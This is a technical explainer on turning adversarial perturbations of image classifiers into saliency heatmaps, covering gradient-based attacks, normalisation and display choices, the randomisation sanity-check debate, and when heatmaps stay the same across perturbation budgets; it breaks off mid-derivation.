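# Saliency maps made from adversarial perturbations, and how they depend on perturbation size

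## What are saliency maps and adversarial perturbations, and how are they related?

A saliency map is a picture that scores each input feature of a machine learning model, usually a pixel of an image, by how much it matters to the model's output. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that is computed to alter the model's output while staying small by a chosen measure. Researchers developed saliency maps to explain image classifiers and adversarial perturbations to fool them, but the calculations are nearly the same, so a perturbation can also serve as a saliency map. A heatmap of how much the perturbation changes each pixel is called an attack map, and the pixels that change most are interpreted as the ones that matter.

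Saliency maps and adversarial perturbations can both be computed from the input gradient. An image classifier computes a score S_c(x) for each class c from the pixel values x and predicts the class with the highest score. The input gradient of a score contains its partial derivative with respect to each pixel value, which measures how fast the score changes when that value increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients for training, produces all of these derivatives in a single backward pass through the network, even for a 224 by 224 colour image with 150,528 pixel values.

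### The gradient saliency map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, arrived at their map by way of a linear classifier, whose score is S_c(x) = w·x + b. There the size of each weight in w measures how much the matching pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image x₀ a linear function approximates it:

S_c(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w is the gradient of S_c at x₀.

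The saliency map is the absolute value of w at each pixel. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three channel values. They also interpreted a large derivative as marking a pixel where a small change moves the score a lot, which is the kind of pixel an attacker looks for.

The maps carry some information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to start a colour-based segmentation routine, drew boxes around the result, and entered the boxes in the 2013 localisation challenge of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With five guesses per image, their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on the localisation task, unlike their system. Part of their accuracy came from the segmentation routine, which spread each map's bright spots over the rest of the object. The raw maps look poor. *On the Connection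 Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) describes the maps of ordinary networks as very unstructured and barely related to the image, and reports clearer maps for networks that resist attack.

### How an attack computes its perturbation

Attacks usually work on the loss L(x, y), the quantity that training drives down. It is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated an attack as a constrained maximisation:

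maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size δ may have under a chosen norm. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel.

The usual loss is L = −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class, so the gradient of p is the gradient of L multiplied by −p. A saliency map of the probability therefore has the same pattern as one of the loss. A map of the raw class score can look different, because pixels can also change the loss by changing the scores of other classes.

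Finding the true maximum is generally out of reach for a large network. One-step attacks settle for a linear approximation. Write g for the gradient of the loss at x. Then L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ, and the attacker only has to make g·δ as large as the budget allows. Under an ℓ2 budget the best δ points along g and uses the full length, which gives the fast gradient method (FGM):

δ = ε g / ‖g‖₂.

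Under an ℓ∞ budget every pixel has its own allowance of ε and should spend all of it in whichever direction raises the loss. Only the signs of g then count. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

δ = ε sign(g).

An ℓ1 budget limits the total change across all pixels, and the best perturbation within it changes only the pixel with the largest gradient magnitude. Each of these perturbations requires one gradient computation, the same as the gradient saliency map. Their names vary; for example, the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists the FGM formula under "Fast Gradient L2".

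To illustrate the differences, suppose an image has three pixels and the gradient of the loss is g = (4, −2, 1). Brightening pixel 1 raises the loss, darkening pixel 2 raises it half as fast, and brightening pixel 3 raises it a quarter as fast. The gradient saliency map is (4, 2, 1). With ε = 0.1, the one-step perturbations are:

| Norm of the budget | Perturbation δ | Predicted rise in the loss, g·δ |
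|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 (FGM) | (0.087, −0.044, 0.022) | 0.458 |
| ℓ∞ (FGSM) | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.7 |
| ℓ1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.4 |

The ℓ2 perturbation is g divided by its length, √21 ≈ 4.58, and multiplied by 0.1. Its absolute values are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, so it gives the same picture as the gradient saliency map. The ℓ∞ perturbation loses the ranking, since all three pixels have the same absolute value. The ℓ1 perturbation keeps only the top pixel. These differences don't matter to an attacker who wants to increase the loss, but they matter a great deal for an explanation, because the choice of norm determines how much of the gradient is preserved.

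Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is a linear model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. For such a model FGSM is exact, meaning that no other perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget increases the loss more. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Yet they remarked that a person looking at the perturbation would not readily connect it with 3s and 7s. This is presumably in part because FGSM uses only the signs of the weights, so a pixel with a negligible weight is changed as much as the pixel with the largest. Still, the model is simple and the attack is optimal, so a perturbation can reflect a model correctly and remain unreadable to a person.

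They also explained why such small changes are enough. If an image has n pixel values and the gradient entries have average size m, FGSM raises the loss by about εmn (in the example, 0.1 × 7/3 × 3 = 0.7). This increase grows with n, even though no pixel value changes by more than ε.

In practice, an attack must also keep every pixel within its valid range, for example 0 to 255, usually by clipping the values, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. Clipping prevents a fully white pixel from brightening, so if the attack would have brightened it, the attack map shows it as unimportant even if its gradient is steep.

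### Attacks with several steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with many small ones:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α sign(∇L(x_t, y)) ).

Each step computes the gradient at the current image x_t, moves every pixel by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies Π, the projection that returns the image to the permitted region. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. The method is called "descent" because it descends the loss with its sign reversed. A run of forty steps requires forty gradient computations, and ten runs from random starting points require four hundred.

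The random starts affect an attack map more than they affect the attack's success. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around single images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs). The final losses were almost the same every time, but the perturbed images were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, with angles between them close to 90°. Two equally successful attacks on one image can therefore have very little in common, and the loss gives no reason to choose one of them as the explanation.

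FGM, FGSM and PGD all need a budget in advance. A minimum-norm attack has none and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ such that x + δ and x receive different predicted classes.

The margin M(x) is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. The prediction changes when the margin falls to zero. For a linear classifier with two classes, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the shortest perturbation from the image to the decision boundary as δ = −M(x) w / ‖w‖₂², where w is now the gradient of the margin. If the three-pixel image has a margin of 0.42, and the margin falls exactly as fast as the loss rises, then w = (−4, 2, −1) and δ = (0.08, −0.04, 0.02). This perturbation has the same gradient pattern as before, but its length is set by the margin instead of a budget.

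For a real network, the DeepFool algorithm repeats the calculation. It linearises the network at the current image, steps to the nearest boundary of the linearised version, and repeats from there until the predicted class changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three rounds are usually enough. However, each round takes more computation than a PGD step, because finding the nearest boundary requires one gradient for every class under consideration. On CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool took 510 milliseconds per image, while FGSM took 50.

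With the extra time, DeepFool found much smaller perturbations, on average about a thirteenth as long as FGSM's on that network. That figure slightly overstates DeepFool's advantage, because the comparison used ℓ2 length, which FGSM does not minimise, and gave FGSM a single ε large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images. On four smaller networks, FGSM's perturbations were only about two to three times as large as DeepFool's in the ℓ∞ norm.

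### From attack to explanation

If we know which small changes to an input alter a classifier's output, we may also know which features the output depends on. Attack maps are based on this idea. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues already assumed it when they wrote that studying perturbations helps to reveal which features a classifier uses.

*Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell, 2019) argues that counterfactual explanations are adversarial perturbations "by a different name". A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. For example, a bank that refused someone a loan at an income of £30,000 would have granted it at £45,000. For an image classifier, searching for the smallest such change is the minimum-norm attack.

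They then pointed out that, in practice, the smallest edit that stops a network from recognizing a bird spreads over the whole image, though one would expect it to fall on the bird. In *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021) also started from doubt about whether imperceptible perturbations alter the regions that matter for the classification.

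A more basic objection is that sensitivity is not the same as contribution. An attribution gives each feature a score meant to measure its contribution to one particular output, and methods such as integrated gradients and Shapley values have rules for dividing that output among the features. A perturbation shows only where a change would have an effect. Suppose pixel 1 of the toy image is black, with the value 0. In a linear model it adds nothing to the score, since its weight is multiplied by zero, yet it is the brightest point of the attack map. A reader who takes the map for an attribution will wrongly conclude that pixel 1 contributed the most to the score.

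An attack map does not always add information to a plain gradient. Most modern networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and compute a single linear function plus a constant on each. Elliott and colleagues noted that if the original and attacked images lie in the same region, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation is the gradient up to scaling. The two maps would then look identical once rescaled for display. An attack map can carry additional information only if the perturbation leaves that region, or if the norm or an added constraint makes its direction differ from the gradient's, and that information may be noise.

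### What an attack map is not

Research on fooling explanations uses adversarial perturbations to change the saliency map instead of the prediction. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for a δ within an ℓ∞ budget that changes the map as much as possible while the predicted class stays the same. One of their attacks lowers the saliency scores of the most important pixels, and another moves the map's centre of mass. An attack map, by contrast, displays a perturbation that is meant to change the prediction. Their work is still relevant to attack maps because plain gradients were among the methods they fooled, and an FGM map is a rescaled gradient.

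The "adversarial saliency map" that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* is used to build an attack, whereas an attack map is made from the finished perturbation. For a chosen target class, each pixel's score is the product of how fast brightening it raises the target's probability and how fast brightening it lowers the combined probability of all other classes. A pixel scores zero if brightening it lowers the target's probability or raises the combined probability of the others. The attack changes the best-scoring pair of pixels, recomputes the map and repeats until the network predicts the target. On MNIST digits, it succeeded in 97.1% of cases and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average.

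The term "perturbation-based explanation" can also mislead, because it covers methods that mask or alter parts of the input and record how the output changes, with no adversary involved. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) noted in *Robust Explainability* that these methods need many passes through the network and so take much more computation than gradients.

### Other explanation methods and the usual tests

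LIME is a perturbation-based method that hides random groups of superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) and fits a linear model to the network's responses. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which use a rule from game theory to divide the difference between an output and a reference output among the features. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients, adds them up, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the image's size.

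Two common tests compare a map with human annotation. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game, in which a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies on the right object. Weak localisation draws a box around the largest connected bright region and counts a success if the overlap with the annotated box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together.

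The deletion and insertion tests score saliency maps without human annotation. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined deletion as removing pixels from an image, most important first, and measuring the area under the curve of the class probability, where a smaller area is better. Insertion adds pixels back to a blurred image in the same order, and a larger area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues preferred these tests to ones based on bounding boxes because a network may recognise a car by the road beneath it, and a bounding-box test would penalise a map that correctly highlighted the road. However, altering the image can also mislead the network, which can classify an oval patch of pixels on a plain canvas as a balloon.

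## How is a perturbation turned into a heatmap?

An attack returns an altered image that usually looks the same as the original. To make an attack map, software subtracts the original from the altered image, reduces the three colour differences at each pixel to one number, and rescales these numbers for display. It may also drop the signs, blur the result or hide everything below a threshold. Every step discards some information, and several can change which pixels appear to matter.

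### From colour differences to one number per pixel

Subtracting the original image from the altered one recovers δ only if the altered image is kept at full precision. An ordinary 8-bit image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, spaced 1/255 ≈ 0.0039 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack that spreads an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image changes each value by only 0.0013. Rounding to the nearest level would erase that change, so the heatmap has to be computed from the unrounded values. The difference also omits the original pixel values, so a change of 0.05 looks the same in the heatmap whether the pixel was black or grey.

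Researchers combine the colour channels in different ways. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value, and Elliott and colleagues averaged the squares. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues, 2020) uses the sum of the absolute values. The choice can change which pixel ranks as more important. Suppose an attack changes pixel A by (2, −2, 2) and pixel B by (4, 0, 0). A ranks higher by the sum of absolute values (6 to 4), but B ranks higher by the maximum (4 to 2). B also ranks higher by the mean square (5.3 to 4), since squaring gives extra weight to large changes. All three rules discard which colour changed.

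None of these methods produces a useful heatmap from an FGSM perturbation. FGSM changes every pixel value by the same magnitude, except where clipping limits the change or the gradient is exactly zero, so the heatmap is uniform everywhere else.

### Signs and smoothing

In an attack map, the sign of a value shows whether the attack brightened or darkened the pixel. Both changes are meant to raise the loss, so dropping the signs loses little information if we only want to know where the network is sensitive. In an attribution, by contrast, the sign shows whether a feature raised or lowered the score, and taking absolute values removes that distinction.

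Some methods for processing attributions delete the negative values instead. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) set them to zero and scaled the rest to sum to one, which predicted people's gaze better than normalisers that kept the negative values. Under this rule, the perturbation of the three-pixel image would become (0.8, 0, 0.2). Pixel 2 would vanish from the heatmap only because the attack darkened it, although it changed half as much as pixel 1. One display in the explanation library TruLens also shows only positive values by default, according to the library's *Visualization Methods* documentation. The display also blurs the map with a radius of 5 and masks values at or below the 50th percentile.

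Blurring replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so it discards fine detail and favours clusters. For example, averaging over 3 by 3 windows reduces a lone pixel of value 1 to 0.11 but leaves the centre of a solid 3 by 3 block of value 0.5 unchanged, so the block becomes the brightest part of the map. If the map keeps the sign of each change, neighbouring positive and negative changes also cancel, so a strong checkerboard pattern blurs to almost nothing.

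Elliott and colleagues squared the changes, which prevents this cancellation, and then applied a Gaussian blur. Their weak localisation results levelled off at a blur of σ = 20 pixels. A Gaussian that wide is about 47 pixels across at half its height, a fifth of the width of a 224-pixel image. A heatmap with that much blur can show where an object is, but not which part of it the attack changed.

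### Rescaling

A normaliser is the operation that brings the raw values into a range that a screen can display. The ℓ2 perturbation of the three-pixel image is a = (0.087, −0.044, 0.022), in the ratio 4 : −2 : 1. Let M be the largest absolute value in the map, here 0.087. The common normalisers then give:

| Normaliser | Formula | Result for the three pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute value | a / M | (1, −0.5, 0.25) |
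| Min-max on signed values | (a − min a) / (max a − min a) | (1, 0, 0.5) |
| Min-max on absolute values | the same, after dropping the signs | (1, 0.33, 0) |
| Squares | a² / M² | (1, 0.25, 0.06) |
| ℓ2 norm | a / ‖a‖₂ | (0.87, −0.44, 0.22) |
| Root mean square | a / √(mean of a²) | (1.51, −0.76, 0.38) |
| Rank | rank of the absolute value / number of pixels | (1, 0.67, 0.33) |

Doubling every value in *a* changes none of these results. Dividing by the largest absolute value, the ℓ2 norm or the root mean square keeps the ratios between pixels and leaves zero at zero. Squaring exaggerates the differences, so pixel 3, which changed a quarter as much as pixel 1, is nearly black. Ranking keeps only the order of the pixels, so it would give the same result if pixel 2 had changed almost as much as pixel 1. The deletion and insertion tests also use only this order, so a normaliser that preserves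 it cannot affect their scores.

Min-max rescaling of signed values moves zero. In the example, a pixel that the attack left alone would land at one third, which is pale blue on a diverging colour scale from blue through white to red. Pixel 3, which the attack brightened, lands at 0.5 and looks white, as if it were unchanged. The position of zero also varies from map to map, so the same colour can represent different changes in different maps.

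Min-max normalisation of the absolute changes sets the least altered pixel to 0, even if that pixel matters. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on two kinds of image network, applies this normalisation to every heatmap before scoring it. The distortion is usually small on a full-size image, because the least altered of 50,176 pixels has hardly changed. It can be severe under an ℓ∞ budget, which tends to produce similar changes everywhere. If the absolute changes run from 0.09 to 0.10, min-max stretches them over the whole range from black to white. If they are all equal, as with FGSM, the formula divides by zero. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) states the formula on the condition that the maximum and minimum differ.

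Zennit, a library for computing attributions, uses min-max by default. Zennit's *Visualizing Results* explains that the software shifts and scales each heatmap so that its own minimum and maximum span all the colours. In its example with absolute values, the code manually sets the bottom of the scale to 0. This turns min-max into division by the largest value, so the three pixels get (1, 0.5, 0.25).

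A single extreme value can spoil division by the largest value. If a larger image contains a stray pixel with the value 40, pixels with the values 4, −2 and 1 shrink to 0.1, −0.05 and 0.025 and look almost black. The usual remedy is to clip the map at a percentile before rescaling:

min(|a|, P) / P, where P is the 99th percentile of the absolute values.

If P is 4, the three pixels return to 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the stray pixel also shows as 1. Margeloiu and colleagues used this method for their maps of skin-cancer classifiers. Its drawback is that the top 1% of pixels, about 500 in a 224 by 224 image, all look equally important.

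Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, uses a different clipping rule. It adds up the absolute values, starting with the largest, until they reach a chosen percentage of the map's total, and sets the cap at the last value added. The documentation for Seldon's Alibi library describes a similar rule with a default of 2%. The two kinds of clipping can produce very different pictures. In a map of 10,000 pixels where 50 have the value 40 and the rest have the value 1, the 99th percentile is 1, so percentile clipping produces a uniformly bright square. Under the 2% rule, the cap is 40, because about six of the strong pixels make up 2% of the total, and the display shows 50 bright dots on a nearly black background.

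Normalisers are also used to compare maps numerically, and one that works well for display may not work well for comparison. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to dividing by the largest value because that value is statistically unstable and tends to grow with the number of pixels. For example, the largest of a thousand draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.2, and the largest of a million about 4.9. They divided by the root mean square instead. They preferred it to the standard deviation, which measures distance from the map's average, because the average has no particular meaning, while zero means that a pixel made no contribution. The same reason applies to an attack map, where zero means that the attack left the pixel unchanged.

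### One scale per image or one scale for all

Most of these recipes scale each map using only its own M, P, or minimum and maximum. Suppose a second image has the perturbation (0.00087, −0.00044, 0.00022), a hundredth as large as the first. Dividing it by its largest value gives (1, −0.5, 0.25) again, so the two heatmaps are identical. A viewer can compare pixels within one heatmap but cannot tell that the attack changed one image a hundred times more than the other.

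Rescaling can make noise look like a pattern. In a thread that andreimargeloiu (2020) opened on Captum's issue tracker, a contributor explained that the library left a map unscaled if all its values were close to zero, because rescaling might magnify noise or floating-point error and mislead the user. Attack maps can have values that small. An ℓ2 budget of 0.1, spread evenly over 150,528 values, changes each by about 0.00026, and squaring reduces that to about 0.00000007. A safeguard designed for attributions could therefore leave a real perturbation unscaled as if it were noise.

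A shared scale uses one M for a whole set of images. The second image then becomes (0.01, −0.005, 0.0025) and looks black beside the first. *Expresso-AI* (2026), a study of networks that diagnose depression from video, uses one scale for all the frames of a clip and lets 2% of the attributions fall outside it. A frame with little relevant content can therefore stay dark, whereas a separate scale would brighten it. The disadvantage is that the strongest map sets the scale for all the others, so faint maps lose visible detail.

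Every FGM perturbation has length ε by construction, so putting the maps on a shared scale can only show how concentrated the changes are, not how strongly the network reacts to them. In a minimum-norm attack, the length varies, and a brighter map means the image's classification is harder to overturn, because the attack had to change the image more before the prediction changed.

### Colours and thresholds

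The colour scale can make a heatmap appear to have structure that is not in the underlying values. In a rainbow scale, the yellow and cyan bands are lighter than the red and blue ends, so a gradual change in the map can look like an edge. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) uses a rainbow scale, from dark blue for irrelevant areas to red for important ones, and describes such scales as controversial but still the norm for saliency maps.

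A threshold goes further and makes the map binary. Its effect depends on the normaliser applied before it. Suppose the object in the three-pixel image covers only pixel 1, and a test measures what share of the map's total lies on the object. Dropping the signs and dividing by the largest absolute value gives the map (1, 0.5, 0.25), so pixel 1 holds 1/1.75 = 57% of the total. Min-max on absolute values raises its share to 75%, and squaring raises it to 76%. If the test instead applies a threshold to (1, 0.5, 0.25) and measures what share of the surviving pixels lies on the object, the result is a third at a threshold of 0.2, a half at 0.4 and 100% at 0.6.

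Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, studied these choices on two sets of synthetic shapes and two sets of medical scans. They computed five measures of agreement between a map and an annotated region, each with and without a threshold. The effect of the threshold depended on both the measure and the spatial pattern of the map. They concluded that agreement with an annotation is not a fixed measure of a map's quality.

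In localisation tests by Elliott and colleagues, how an attack map ranked against other methods depended on the rule for selecting bright pixels. They compared ten existing methods with an ordinary ℓ2 attack map, made without the constraint they had designed to keep the perturbation on the object, on 2,000 ImageNet images. They tried several selection rules and searched for the best setting of each. When the rule kept pixels above a fixed value, the attack map had an error rate of 50%, worse than eight of the ten methods, including integrated gradients at 44%. When the rule kept a fixed percentage of the brightest pixels, the attack map's error fell to 47%, lower than that of all ten, and integrated gradients rose to 51%. Sampling error on 2,000 images is about one percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal.

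The order of the steps may be part of the reason. Elliott and colleagues rescaled each map to between 0 and 1 before blurring it, and the blur lowered isolated peaks. This makes a fixed threshold hard to reach for a map of scattered peaks, whereas selecting a fixed percentage of the map depends only on the ranking of the blurred values.

These choices rarely get as much attention as the explanation method. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that researchers should report a heatmap together with the assumptions behind it, and they organise those assumptions around five mathematical choices, such as the baseline and the path of integration. All five concern how a method computes its scores, not how the scores are displayed. Yet in the localisation results, the thresholding rule alone determined whether a low-compute attack beat integrated gradients.

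### The dispute over the randomisation test

The best-known argument about display choices is about whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps after each step. A map that explains the trained network should change when the weights are replaced. They compared the maps by Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For several methods the correlation stayed high, and they concluded that random networks produce explanations similar to those of trained ones.

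One of these methods was integrated gradients. It averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image, here a black one, to the actual image, then multiplies the average at each pixel by the difference between the two images. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about*, the workshop paper, that the high correlation came from how the maps were processed in the study they were answering. Both had helped invent integrated gradients, so they had a stake in the answer, but their argument is easy to check.

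Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST digit are black. They match the black baseline, so integrated gradients gives them a score of exactly zero whatever the network has learned. Once the signs are gone, these zeros share the lowest rank in both maps, and the maps agree on most of their pixels automatically. If two maps share a fraction f of zeros and their other absolute values are independent, the expected rank correlation for a large map is

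3f / (3f + (1 − f)²).

The rank correlation is 0.86 for f = 0.5 and 0.98 for f = 0.8, so two unrelated maps can look almost identical by this measure. Keeping the signs puts the zeros in the middle of both rankings, between the negative and positive values, where they no longer create a correlation.

Measurements on 50 MNIST digits agreed with this account. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0 as they randomised the network. It settled at about 0.4 when they used absolute values and excluded the black pixels. They traced this remaining correlation to the multiplication by the pixel values. If two random vectors are multiplied by the same digit, the absolute values of the results have an average correlation of about 0.42.

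Sundararajan and Taly also criticised how the maps were displayed, because rescaling each map to run from 0 to 255 hides how strong the attributions are. Integrated gradients scores must add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the image and for the baseline. This sum shrank towards zero as the weights became random, so a shared scale would have revealed the change. However, they examined only one method on MNIST, and they said they had not shown that explanation methods are trustworthy.

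Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues took up the criticism of their original work in a larger study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They displayed maps with and without signs and calculated the correlation for each. For integrated gradients on an ImageNet network, the signed correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The correlation of absolute values stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible in the heatmap. They took this as a warning, because people look at the picture and not at the correlation. Both sides were largely right, since the attributions did depend on the trained weights but a viewer of the unsigned heatmap could not see it.

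Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the larger test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed. An FGM map is a rescaled gradient, so it should pass too, though passing may mean less than it seems to.

The normalisation in that study can also be read in more than one way. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* says that maps are normalised to the range −1 to 1, and that the unsigned display then takes absolute values. Binder and colleagues describe the original normalisation as division by the largest absolute value, while Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe it as rescaling by the minimum and maximum. For the three-pixel perturbation, division by the largest absolute value gives (1, −0.5, 0.25), and min-max rescaling to the same range gives (1, −1,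 0). After taking absolute values, pixel 2 is half as bright as pixel 1 in the first map and equally bright in the second.

Later work questioned what passing the randomisation test proves. Binder and colleagues showed that noise does extremely well on it, because two unrelated noise maps have zero covariance, which counts as the greatest possible change under the similarity measures. Rescaling the maps doesn't fix this, because the covariance stays zero. A scattered attack map could pass for the same reason. Binder and colleagues also covered the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred patches and measured how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients and integrated gradients on this measure, despite failing the randomisation test. They accepted the test as a check for whether randomisation has any effect on a map, but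 not as a way to rank methods that pass. Whether guided backpropagation passes also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), both it and plain gradients passed on images built so that only one of several objects determined the label.

Hedström and colleagues endorsed dividing by the root mean square and tried to remove the advantage of noise by averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the input. The largest gap in similarity between methods shrank from about 0.50 to 0.46 on one network and from 0.38 to 0.34 on another, and the relative performance of gradient-based methods worsened the most. Noise in the maps therefore explains some of the differences between methods, but apparently not most of them. Their second proposal measures how much the entropy of a map's values rises when all the network's weights are randomised. This measure keeps the signs of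 the values and needs no separate normaliser. No method consistently scored best on it across the networks and datasets they tried.

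## When does the heatmap stay the same whatever the size of the perturbation?

A heatmap is the same for every perturbation budget if two conditions hold. First, the attack changes the image in a fixed direction, so a larger budget multiplies every change by the same factor. Second, the normaliser cancels that factor. FGM without clipping meets the first condition, and dividing by the largest absolute value meets the second.

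### The basic result

Suppose the perturbation for budget ε is δ(ε) = s(ε)u, where s(ε) is a positive number and the direction u does not depend on ε. Suppose also that the normaliser N ignores positive factors, meaning that N(ca) = N(a) for every map a and every c > 0. Then

N(δ(ε)) = N(s(ε)u) = N(u).

The right-hand side does not contain ε, which proves the result. The result also holds when the usual steps are applied before rescaling. Doubling the perturbation doubles its absolute values, channel sums and blurred version, and quadruples its squares. In each case N cancels the common factor.

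For the three-pixel image, FGM gives (0.087, −0.044, 0.022) at ε = 0.1 and (0.0087, −0.0044, 0.0022) at ε = 0.01. Dividing each perturbation by its largest absolute value gives (1, −0.5, 0.25) both times, so the heatmaps are identical and don't show which attack succeeded. If the margin is linear and starts at 0.42, the larger perturbation lowers it to −0.04 and changes the predicted class, while the smaller one lowers it only to 0.37 and leaves the class unchanged.

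The fixed direction is also necessary if the normaliser keeps signs and ratios, as division by the largest absolute value does. Two perturbations then give the same map only if one is a positive multiple of the other. If the normaliser replaces values with ranks, the direction can change without affecting the map as long as the order of the pixels stays the same.

### Which normalisers cancel the size

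The table shows the two FGM perturbations under six display rules. M is the largest absolute value in each map, and every row except the first uses absolute values.

| Display rule | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by M, keeping signs | (1, −0.5, 0.25) | (1, −0.5, 0.25) |
| Min-max | (1, 0.33, 0) | (1, 0.33, 0) |
| Rank | (1, 0.67, 0.33) | (1, 0.67, 0.33) |
| Show changes above 0.01 | all three pixels | no pixels |
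| Fixed colour scale from 0 to 0.1 | (0.87, 0.44, 0.22) | (0.09, 0.04, 0.02) |
| Divide by M + 0.01 | (0.90, 0.45, 0.22) | (0.47, 0.23, 0.12) |

Dividing a map by any of its norms also keeps the heatmap the same when the map is rescaled. For example, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides each attribution map by its own ℓ1 norm. Clipping at a percentile works too, because the percentile grows in proportion to the map. Min-max normalization works because the scale factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* uses min-max so that its tests measure where the relevance lies and not the arbitrary scale of each method.

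A fixed threshold makes the heatmap depend on the budget only if it is applied before the rescaling. After division by M, both maps are (1, −0.5, 0.25), so a threshold of 0.4 on the absolute values keeps pixels 1 and 2 at either budget. A colour scale shared by many images also leaves the heatmaps unchanged if it is scaled to the largest change in the set and every image has the same budget. If the set mixes budgets, the heatmaps depend on them.

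Programmers often add a tiny number such as 10⁻⁸ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This makes no visible difference to most maps, but it can darken a map of squared changes. If an attack spreads an ℓ2 budget of ε = 0.1 evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, the squared changes are so small that the brightest pixel reaches 0.87 instead of 1. At ε = 0.01 it reaches only 0.06, and the heatmap looks almost black. Captum's rule of leaving near-zero maps unscaled fails for a similar reason.

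Rounding pixel values also makes the heatmap depend on the size of the perturbation. In an 8-bit image, the three changes at ε = 0.01 round to 2, −1 and 1 brightness levels, so pixel 3 looks as important as pixel 2. At ε = 0.1 they round to 22, −11 and 6, which nearly preserves the original ratios.

### Attacks with a fixed direction

One-step attacks compute the gradient at the original image and use ε only to scale the resulting perturbation. The perturbation's direction is therefore the same at every ε for any differentiable model, even if the loss is highly curved, provided that the gradient is not zero and no pixel needs clipping.

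A one-step attack gives the same heatmap at every budget, but its perturbation is not necessarily the most damaging one for that budget. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the loss after a one-step attack falls short of the true maximum by an amount of order ε², where ε is the budget. Cutting the budget to a tenth cuts the bound on this shortfall to about a hundredth. At a large budget, the heatmap may no longer resemble the most damaging perturbation.

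The best perturbation also has a fixed direction if the network is linear over the relevant distance. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, call the record of which units are active the activation pattern. As long as a perturbation leaves this pattern unchanged, the class scores are exactly linear functions of the input plus constants. If the runner-up class also stays the same, so is the margin:

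M(x + δ) = M(x) + w·δ.

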